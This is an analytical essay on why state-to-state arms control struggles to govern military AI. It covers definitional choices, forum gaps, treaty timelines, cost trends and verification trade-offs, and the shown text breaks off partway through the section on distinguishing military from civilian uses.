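# The limits of arms control between states for governing artificial intelligence, and what non-state processes can add

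## What arms control is and why companies now lead AI

Arms control consists of agreements between states to limit which weapons they build, how many they hold, to whom they sell them and how they use them in war. The best-known agreements date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles, though prohibitions on poisoned weapons go back to antiquity. Since the 2010s, diplomats and researchers have debated whether arms control can also govern military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). These range from logistics and the sorting of surveillance images to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. AI is hard to fit into arms control because companies build most advanced AI and sell it mainly for civilian work, whereas governments built the nuclear weapons they later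 agreed to limit. The debate therefore covers both treaties and non-state processes, meaning rule-making, review, monitoring or persuasion led by companies, researchers, professional bodies or campaign groups.

### The forms of arms control

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines arms control as mutually agreed restraints, usually between states, on developing, producing, stockpiling, spreading, deploying or using military capabilities. These agreements can be bilateral or multilateral. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives a similar definition but spells out how informal arms control can be. It may be a binding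 treaty, a custom that becomes law, a declaration without legal force, or a tacit understanding in which both sides hold back.

The restraint itself comes in several forms:

- A ban rules a weapon out altogether. Members of the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines may not make, stockpile or use them.
- A numerical limit leaves the weapon legal and caps the quantity. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers accepted ceilings on the tonnage of their battleships, largely to escape a ruinous building race.
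- A limit on use lets states own a weapon but not fight with it, or not in certain ways. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 states gave up using poison gas in war, and many of them kept stocks of it.
- An export limit restricts who else can get a weapon or the technology behind it. The roughly forty states in the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of arms and sensitive goods, and each licenses its own exports of them.
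- A confidence-building measure removes nothing and only makes behavior easier to read. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches.

States mostly compete in weapons without any agreement, according to CNAS. It says the exceptions depend on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible or destabilizing people find it, and on whether the parties can keep a promise and check that others are keeping it. Governments accepted a ban on permanently blinding lasers partly because they lost little by it, since lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily remain legal. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed once commanders found that they could not fight effectively within them. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but the states that have them keep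 them because no other weapon does what they do. CNAS therefore thinks a ban on every military use of AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is too widely available and too useful, but that limits on particular uses might work.

Arms control is distinct from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. Humanitarian law requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it prohibits indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury. These rules apply to every weapon, including those invented after states wrote them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would forbid it. Military AI is therefore already subject to international law. But Boulanin and colleagues note that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control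 over the use of force, and states disagree about whether it should.

It also does not cover what they call strategic risks, such as an arms race, or an early-warning system built on machine learning that falsely reports an attack and leaves commanders minutes to decide. Something close to this happened without machine learning in September 1983, when a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. States might need to negotiate limits specifically for these risks.

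### From a problem to a national law

Boulanin and colleagues reduce the arms-control process to three steps. First, someone identifies a problem with a particular weapon or technology. States then agree on an instrument that limits its development, production, spread and use. Finally, each state implements the agreement at home, using national laws such as export licensing to make its companies and universities comply. Landmines roughly followed this sequence, with injuries leading to a treaty, and then to domestic legislation and the destruction of stocks. Companies and universities enter the process only at the last step, when they have to follow the rules.

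The 2020 paper identifies three difficulties in putting AI through this process. One is conceptual: states need a shared idea of what they are limiting and the harm it does. AI is intangible and complex, and only some of its many military uses are dangerous. It could also come up in any of the separate forums that states have set up for nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. The paper adds that no event had yet impressed the problem on governments, as mine injuries had done for landmines. That point is now dated, because the war in Ukraine has since seen many events involving drones with AI features.

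The sequencing difficulty is that arms control usually reacts to a problem that has already appeared and takes years or decades to produce a result, while AI changes much faster. UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace began in 1998, and talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, began in 2014. Both had moved very slowly by 2020. The ban on blinding laser weapons is an exception, because states agreed on it before any army had put such a weapon into service.

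Arms control is politically difficult because only governments decide what to regulate, how, and for whom. If the governments that matter do not want a limit, there is none. According to a 2020 paper, China, Russia and the United States had little faith in each other's commitment to arms control and a strong interest in keeping their own AI development unrestricted.

They conclude that other processes might need to complement arms control on military AI, though the difficulties do not make arms control irrelevant or unable to govern military AI effectively. They argue that because civilians lead in AI innovation while states run multilateral arms control, an approach that brings together researchers, companies, officials and civil society could supply something that treaty talks lack. They mainly have in mind responsible innovation, in which developers look for and reduce a technology's possible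 harms during research and design.

The inference is stronger for the conceptual and sequencing difficulties than for the political one. Engineers can explain a technology that diplomats do not understand, and they are involved years before a treaty could be in place. But a government may understand a capability and still want it, and no laboratory can consent to limits on the government's behalf. Boulanin and colleagues reply that voluntary principles carry lower political stakes, so wary governments may join a discussion they would avoid if the aim were a treaty. That seems right about starting the discussion, but the stakes are low because nobody has to give anything up.

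A government could instead respond to civilian leadership in AI by hiring more engineers and regulating the companies more strictly. This would still be the final step of arms control, carried out more forcefully. How much either response is needed depends on how large the civilian lead is.

### How far companies lead

Companies now produce nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, lists 95 such models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 percent) and universities produced one. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from other kinds of organization. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

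The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical significance or citations, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census. A model trained in secret by a defense ministry could not appear on it. The count also gives minor and major releases equal weight and does not show who paid for the work. It therefore shows only that companies dominate the AI that the public knows about.

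Spending is a partial check on the size of the hidden part, because very large secret projects need very large sums. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October guidance for 2026 capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 to $740 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also gives two of the components, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft. Not all of this money is for AI, but it goes "primarily" on equipment for AI data centers, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The total leaves out spending by other companies and running costs such as researchers' salaries.

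The nearest military equivalent is the $102.5 billion that the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, requested from Congress in April 2026 for next-generation technology and autonomy. The request is for fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026, and is about a seventh of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. According to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), $53.6 billion would go to drones, including $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for supply networks. The remaining $48.9 billion includes $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $0.5 billion for showcase AI projects and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. That remainder is roughly a fifteenth of the companies' figure, and the department intends some of the money to last several years.

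The department may not get the money. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department hoped to obtain the whole sum, as part of a $350 billion portion of the budget, through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported in November that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's own bill, summarized in its *Defense, 2027*, has $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $6.2 billion every three days.

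The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for one autonomous warfare office in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

Secret programs could change these ratios but probably not the ranking. Even if classified American spending on AI equaled the entire $102.5 billion request, the total would be under a third of what four companies plan to invest. The comparison also omits AI inside ordinary weapons programs. MeriTalk, a trade publication, puts the request for AI and joint command systems together at $58.5 billion, about $12.5 billion more than the infrastructure line alone. None of these sums includes spending by other countries' armed forces.

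The comparison is least reliable for China, where company money and state money are hard to separate. Quartz, summarizing the Stanford report, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but adds that Chinese government guidance funds (state-backed investment funds) have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI companies since 2000. That estimate covers a quarter of a century, so it cannot simply be added to an annual figure. Still, it means that a Chinese model can count as an industry product even when the state is one of the investors. AI development can be "civilian-led" in the sense that civilians do the work, even where the state can give the orders.

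Armed forces have responded by buying AI from these companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell general-purpose models to the public. The 2027 budget request also supports the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines surveillance data and helps staff find targets. SamSearch's *Pentagon Accelerates AI and Drone Programs with $54.6B Investment* puts the number of AI users in the Pentagon at 1.5 million, up from 80,000 a year earlier. This figure comes from a trade site and is uncertain, and it may include people who only use AI to draft emails.

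A contract ceiling is also only the most an agency may spend, and purchases by intelligence agencies seldom become public. Even if it spent the full $200 million, the military would be a modest customer for a company of Google's size, whereas it is almost the only customer for a builder of nuclear submarines. It therefore has less influence over what a company like Google makes next.

### What this does to a negotiation

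When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear warheads, their governments owned the warheads, and the experts worked on government programs. Private companies now own the leading AI systems and employ most of the people who build and understand them.

Companies increasingly withhold technical details of their AI systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. A foreign ministry has to ask the company what such a system can do, or test it from the outside. Boulanin and colleagues found that the talks on autonomous weapons had trouble drawing on technical expertise from the AI sector, and that civilians in the sector seemed to have limited awareness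 of what their work might do in military use. Customers in many countries get AI systems by subscription or download, often before any government has considered whether the systems are military goods.

This is a serious obstacle, but a treaty can still cover a technology that is in civilian hands. The chemical industry is mostly private, and states impose declarations and inspections on it under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The national laws of two states would also cover most leading AI, since 50 of the 95 notable models had developers in the United States and 30 in China (a joint project can count for both). CNAS argues that arms control becomes more feasible when fewer states have to agree. But the United States and China were both on the 2020 list of governments with little faith in each other's commitments.

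### Commercial drones

Small drones are a case in which a civilian product has already gone to war on a large scale. They are dual-use goods. According to SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. In arms control it now means anything with both civilian and military uses. (Some writers stretch it to any harmful use that the developers did not intend, such as fraud or political manipulation.)

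Manufacturers design these drones for farming, photography and recreation, and increasingly add AI features that let them navigate by themselves and identify and follow people or objects. Soldiers want much the same features for finding targets. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the commercial market, has said it unequivocally opposes the weaponization of its products. It suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both countries' armies have used its drones in huge numbers to watch the enemy, direct artillery and drop grenades.

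Arms control probably would not have caught this. The drone was sold as a flying camera and became a weapon only when soldiers tied explosives to it. A treaty on armed drones would not have covered it, and a treaty on all small drones would have mostly restricted farmers and photographers. National export law could restrict the manufacturer, and China tightened its controls on some drones in 2023, more than a year into the full-scale war.

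The company's own opposition was no more effective. DJI knew its product and publicly objected to its military use, which is more than many developers do. Smaller AI companies commonly told SIPRI that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. But despite DJI's objection, a drone can pass from a retailer to a volunteer to a front-line unit without the maker having any say. This counts against the hope that civilian developers who are aware of military use and willing to restrain it can do so by themselves.

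It is unclear how far the example of drones in Ukraine applies to AI in general, because the drones' low price and ease of flying may have mattered as much as any AI inside them. Armies have also always repurposed civilian goods, and SIPRI itself notes that Toyota pickup trucks became the favorite vehicle of the terrorist group ISIS. SIPRI argues that AI differs because it lowers the skill needed to cause harm, lets a few people act at much larger scale, and may open up new kinds of harm, as when researchers showed that a generative model could design new toxic molecules. Its evidence for these differences comes mostly from cyberattacks, faked media and chemistry.

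Drones also differ from many AI models in how customers get them. DJI lost control of its drones once they left the warehouse. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that passes customers' requests to a model on servers the developer controls or rents. A company that sells access this way can set conditions on military use and cut off a customer who breaks them. The next most common form of release was the open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement, so the developer has roughly as little control over the model as DJI had over drones it had shipped.

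## Defining what a treaty would limit, and keeping the definition current

A treaty needs a line that governments can put into words and can recognize when somebody crosses it. A defense ministry has to tell its own forces and suppliers what they may no longer do, and it has to identify another country's breach without a dispute over vocabulary. "No poison gas" meets that need fairly well. "No AI" does not, as Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue, because people disagree about which software counts as AI. (Their article is the journal version of the CNAS report, which they also wrote.)

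Drafters can also define a limit clearly but too narrowly. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed because canisters were not projectiles.

More recent drafters have kept the prohibition short and bargained over the definitions instead. States that join the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area, promise never to use them "under any circumstances". But the definition leaves out munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronics to destroy and deactivate itself. According to CNAS, Australia made sure the definition excluded one of its anti-tank artillery shells. Such detailed definitions work for munitions because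 engineers can count and weigh them, but it is less obvious what to count for AI. The candidates are the technique, the computing hardware, the weapon, and the conduct of whoever uses it.

### Four places to draw the line

The most literal limit would prohibit a technique, such as machine learning in weapons, or ban AI from armed forces altogether. A general prohibition would cover many uses that worry nobody. CNAS expects many military applications to be tasks like predicting when an engine part will fail or processing images faster, and it compares "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Such a pledge would have left unclear whether a civilian railway could carry troops.

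A ban on machine learning in weapons would be narrower, but it would not cover autonomous weapons that don't use it. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on ships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, using radar and conventional programming. Engineers could also replace machine learning with a permitted method that made a weapon behave the same way and do the same harm.

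Hardware is easier to identify. Developers train leading models on thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks, and only a few countries control the equipment for making those chips. Lamberth and Scharre add that a limit on chips could work even if some were smuggled, since a handful is of little use to someone who needs thousands. Outsiders can also roughly estimate who has how much computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

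A hardware limit would unintentionally restrict most of the civilian AI industry, along with weather forecasters and drug researchers who use the same chips. It would also miss any system that needs little computing power. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it once, so a limit becomes much less effective when a trained model leaks or its developer releases it. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Software that steers a small drone needs even less computing power.

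Companies and smugglers also adapt to a hardware limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slower versions that fell just under the thresholds, and a year later the United States tightened the rule. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

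A limit on the weapon itself could be based on features that are visible from outside and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Similarly, the negotiators of several Cold War treaties were worried about nuclear warheads but limited whole classes of missiles, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

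But such a rule would also forbid small attack drones that a human steers through a camera, which armies now value highly. It would not cover larger drones, and it would cover a commercial quadcopter only once a soldier attached a grenade to it, as the DJI case showed.

Governments could instead define the weapon by function and limit autonomous weapons as such. Read strictly, the usual definition covers the Phalanx and possibly the ordinary land mine, but not software that proposes targets to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. It also fits poorly with existing law. Campaigners against autonomous weapons regard machine targeting as the danger, but the 2008 ban on cluster munitions treats a simple form of it as one of several safeguards. To qualify for the ban's exemption, a weapon's bomblets must be able to detect and engage their own targets, because a bomblet that finds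 a tank is less likely to lie in a field and kill a farmer.

Rules on conduct restrict what users do with a technology and place no limits on the chip or the drone itself. Governments could agree that a human must always take the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how armed ones should signal before they escalate. Lamberth and Scharre propose such an agreement for ships, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Each navy could write its own software, provided its ships followed the rules.

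A limit on use overreaches least, though requiring a human to approve every shot would hamper defenses that have only seconds to stop a missile. It leaves armies free to build, stockpile and export the system. Adversaries also cannot see some uses, including the part AI plays in nuclear command. And an army that already owns a weapon can quickly abandon its restraint. CNAS suspects that restraint over gas, submarines and bombing in the world wars might have been easier if the armed forces had not had the weapons at the outset.

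None of these definitions covers all of military AI, and each suits different concerns. Limits on hardware are the natural way to restrict the most capable general-purpose models, at least until someone has trained them. Limits on physical features suit cheap drones. Limits on conduct suit nuclear command and encounters at sea, where the danger lies in a particular decision. Defining the limit by technique does not seem to suit any of the concerns. Several narrow agreements are therefore more plausible than a single AI treaty.

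Where a treaty should draw the line can also change. In October 2022, CNAS was unsure how long laboratories would keep buying so much computing power, and it treated hardware as one option among several. In their 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre called restricting large-scale computing "particularly attractive".

### The record of earlier limits

Narrow limits on weapons have a long history. An appendix to the CNAS report lists 44 attempts, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The list comes from Scharre's 2020 doctoral dissertation at King's College London. The report introduces its case studies simply as a series running from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They include binding treaties, informal export arrangements and tacit restraint, such as the American and Soviet decisions to hold back on neutron bombs. Sorting the verdicts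 into groups gives this tally:

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 25 | Japan's near-ban on making firearms (1607–1867); nuclear weapons on the seabed; blinding lasers |
| Partly successful, or overtaken by technology | 4 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Missile defenses; intermediate-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Naval limits between the world wars |
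| Failed | 6 | The papal ban on crossbows; rules for submarines; bombing undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient rules on poisoned arrows |

The 25 successes among the 44 entries on CNAS's list do not give the odds for AI. The list contains only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Some treaties appear more than once, such as the Outer Space Treaty, which has one entry for weapons of mass destruction in space and another for weapons on the moon. Several successes required the parties to give up almost nothing. CNAS counts the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed as a success because no government put them there, but nobody knows whether any government would have done so without the treaty.

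The explanation is more useful than the score. Drawing on the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the report separates a limit's desirability from its feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, and on whether the weapon threatens the political order. The popes, for example, probably objected to the crossbow because it let a peasant kill a knight. Feasibility depends on whether states can keep a promise and check that others are keeping it, how clear the rule is, and how many states have to agree.

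On this account, limits hold during a war mainly because each side fears that the enemy will answer in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. A mistake can therefore end restraint. Britain and Germany began the Second World War avoiding each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. This should worry anyone who plans to govern autonomous weapons by rules of conduct, since a software fault could cause a similar accident and the other side would have no way of knowing it was one.

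Outright bans have also held better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The 1980 protocol on land mines, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), let armies lay mines near towns only if they marked the minefields or placed them close to a military objective. Many armies ignored these conditions, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and its members have since removed or destroyed over 53 million of them. CNAS cites this, along with the failed rules on submarines and bombing, as evidence that simplicity helps.

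Simplicity probably helps, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Governments tend to accept outright bans on weapons they can do without and to insist on exceptions for weapons they need. They considered banning submarines in 1921 and 1922 but never ratified a ban. The rules they adopted instead required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by even a lightly armed merchant ship. A flat ban might have collapsed as quickly as those rules did. If so, the military value of an AI application would matter more than how simply the rule was worded.

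Lamberth and Scharre think limits on particular uses of AI are possible, and they cite as a precedent that governments once restricted bullets designed to explode inside the body while leaving other exploding projectiles alone. They think such limits may be easier before armed forces come to depend on the application, and they list preemptive bans that have held, including those on biological weapons and on using the environment as a weapon. But many armed forces already believe that AI will change war decisively, which makes them reluctant to give anything up even where that belief is wrong. Arms control in the industrial age gives a rough idea of the effort needed. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss it, and much of what they agreed did not survive the wars.

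### Gaps between forums

Even a well-defined limit needs a forum with a mandate to discuss it, and governments have divided AI among forums according to its purpose. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, adopted by member states in September 2024, makes its commitments "in the non-military domain". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) then set up two bodies that the Compact had promised, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters. This limit was deliberate, and according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it first appeared explicitly in the June 2025 draft, several months into the negotiation.

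The military side has the opposite gap. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to retirement, but it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The CCW talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons.

A company might release a general-purpose model for anyone to download, and an army might adapt it to sort intelligence and propose targets to its officers. The Global Dialogue has open AI models on its agenda but may not discuss their military use. Diplomats working on military AI can discuss the army's system but not the civilian release that made it possible. The system is outside the scope of the CCW discussions because an officer still decides whether to attack. None of these forums has a mandate to address both the model's release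 and its use by the army.

One reason to keep the subjects apart is that a government that refuses to discuss its arsenal may still cooperate on safety standards or on helping poorer countries use AI, and it might walk out if the two were combined. The exclusions also apply only to these processes. The UN Security Council, for example, discussed AI and international peace in July 2023, and the 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of industry and scientists as well as governments. But more forums will not help if they keep the same division. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added a forum on military uses of AI, but a forum limited to those uses would still leave out civilian development.

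### How long treaties take

Even after diplomats have decided what to limit and where to negotiate, they need time to reach an agreement and bring it into force. The table measures the time from the start of formal talks to entry into force. Informal meetings and campaigns often began years earlier. Campaigners launched their joint effort against land mines in 1992, for example. Experts met informally on autonomous weapons from 2014, but the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of state delegations, first took up the subject in November 2017.

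| Agreement | Formal talks began | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | 2009 | 2011 | Just under 2 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1999 | About 2.5 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2007 | 2010 | About 3.5 |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | 1994 | 1998 | About 4.5 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1988 | About 6.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | About 17 |
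| Limits on autonomous weapons | 2017 | None agreed | 9 so far |

The treaties that were negotiated quickly had advantages that AI lacks. New START renewed an arrangement that two governments had been running for decades. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions were quick to negotiate because willing states left the CCW, which requires consensus, and negotiated without waiting for the United States, Russia and China. None of the three has joined either treaty. The talks on autonomous weapons have stayed inside the CCW, where governments agreed in November 2026 to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

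How much AI changes while a treaty is being drafted depends on the measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If diplomats spend two years drafting a limit and the trend holds, a score that cost $169 to reach when they started would cost about $1 when they finished (13 × 13 = 169).

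The average conceals how much the price decline slows over time. When AI first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that level falls about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly in between, the price falls roughly 350-fold in the first two years and at most about 22-fold in the next two. Diplomats who write rules for the newest capabilities are therefore regulating the part of the field where prices fall fastest.

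Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in cost at 5- to 10-fold a year, or 25- to 100-fold over two years. It cites earlier work with annual figures from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even the lowest of these rates gives a roughly tenfold fall in two years. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

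The benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and do not measure military use. An army that wants to use AI also needs sensors, data from real battlefields, secure radio links, testing and trained crews, and the cost of those does not fall 13-fold every year. A falling price mainly shows that more people can afford something AI could already do, and does not show that any armed force has gained a new capability.

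Keeping a definition current matters most for limits tied to cost or computing power. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, if diplomats set a ceiling on training computation at the start of a two-year negotiation, by the end it would allow systems as capable as those that had initially needed about six times the ceiling. A rule that a human must decide on nuclear launches would be unaffected, because its meaning does not depend on the cost of computing.

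The systems armies have put into service are a better sign of how quickly they are moving. As recently as 2020, SIPRI wrote that no weapon using machine learning was in service, but Ukrainian and Russian forces now fly attack drones whose image-recognition software can keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly noted that states had begun to integrate AI into weapons and into systems that support military operations. Activists cited by ABC News believe that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few places but not widely.

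These reports describe two kinds of drone. The first follows a target its operator has chosen. It uses machine learning, but under the usual definition it is not an autonomous weapon, because a human selected the target. The second chooses its own targets. Evidence for the first kind is plentiful, but evidence for the second is much thinner and comes largely from people who campaign against such drones. So although armies already depend on machine learning in weapons generally, there may still be time to act before they depend on fully autonomous weapons.

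### Rules that age slowly

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, adopted before any army had fielded one, is the best evidence that governments can act in time. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on power or wavelength. Its drafters therefore avoided guessing how the technology would develop, and the protocol applies to a laser built in 2026 as well as it did to one built in 1995. CNAS recommends that preemptive bans on other new technologies also be defined by what the weapon is meant to do, since technical details are likely to change.

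The approach only partly transfers to AI. Armies gave up little under the laser ban, which covered an injury that any doctor can recognize. AI causes no characteristic injury, since an autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as other weapons. "Specifically designed" is also a weak test for general-purpose models. A company that trains a model to write software and answer questions has not designed it to find targets, even if an army later uses it for that. The test would work better for a finished weapon with a single purpose.

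Rules on conduct generally stay current longer than lists of devices. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters applies whatever the equipment, so it covered drones as soon as they existed. But such rules can rest on hidden assumptions about technology. In 1907 governments prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities without foreseeing how poorly air defenses would protect any city. The submarine rules had a similar flaw. Rules that permit a weapon but restrict its use also have the worst record in wartime, so armies may abandon a rule on AI within weeks of a war breaking out even if it has stayed current for decades.

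Some treaties combine a durable rule with a list that the parties can revise. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. A separate annex lists chemicals for declaration and inspection, and members can change it without renegotiating or re-ratifying the treaty. If the convention's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, all the members decide together.

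The procedure works, but slowly. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the list, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Members agreed to add the Novichok group in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. Novichoks were already illegal before they were listed, because the general ban covered them.

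An AI treaty could borrow this design. The main text would prohibit a purpose or a kind of conduct, and an annex would hold the numbers that go out of date, such as computing thresholds or the size of drones. Updating these numbers would be harder than adding a chemical to a list, because a chemical has a fixed structure that a laboratory can identify. AI thresholds would need changing every year or so, and states would have to negotiate each change because it would affect some countries' companies more than others'. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their export lists regularly, but only by consensus. Updating an annex also cannot fix a treaty that limits the wrong thing. If the treaty capped training computation, diplomats could lower the cap each year and still miss a small model running on a drone.

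## Checking whether states comply

A government that gives up a military use of AI will want to know whether its rivals have given it up too. Diplomats use the term "verification" for gathering and judging evidence of whether they have. In principle, a state could remove almost all doubt about its compliance by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time. States hardly ever agree to this, because the inspectors would see much more than the weapons they came to count.

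### How much monitoring a state can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must meet two conflicting requirements. It must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

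In simplified form, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if:

*monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ monitoring the inspected state can tolerate*

Both quantities are chances of detecting a violation within a given period. To use invented numbers, suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25 percent, since 0.25 × 30 equals 0.75 × 10. If the banned weapon is worth 90 to the state, the chance has to reach 75 percent. A state that will accept inspections with at most a 50 percent chance of catching it could join the first agreement but not the second.

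In the full model, a deal needs more monitoring the faster a state could acquire the banned weapon and the more that weapon would shift the balance of power. A limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads would matter more. If satellites and spies already detect enough, the parties can make a deal without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The two could agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

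Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. However, Iraq also planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

These cases show that the trade-off is common, but not what share of failed negotiations it explains. In the model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. False alarms seem likely with AI because a permitted computing job can look much like a prohibited one. Agreement may therefore be harder than the model implies.

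### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label says little about whether states can control it. They replace it with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it depends on four attributes:

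- Physical properties such as size and shape. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks.
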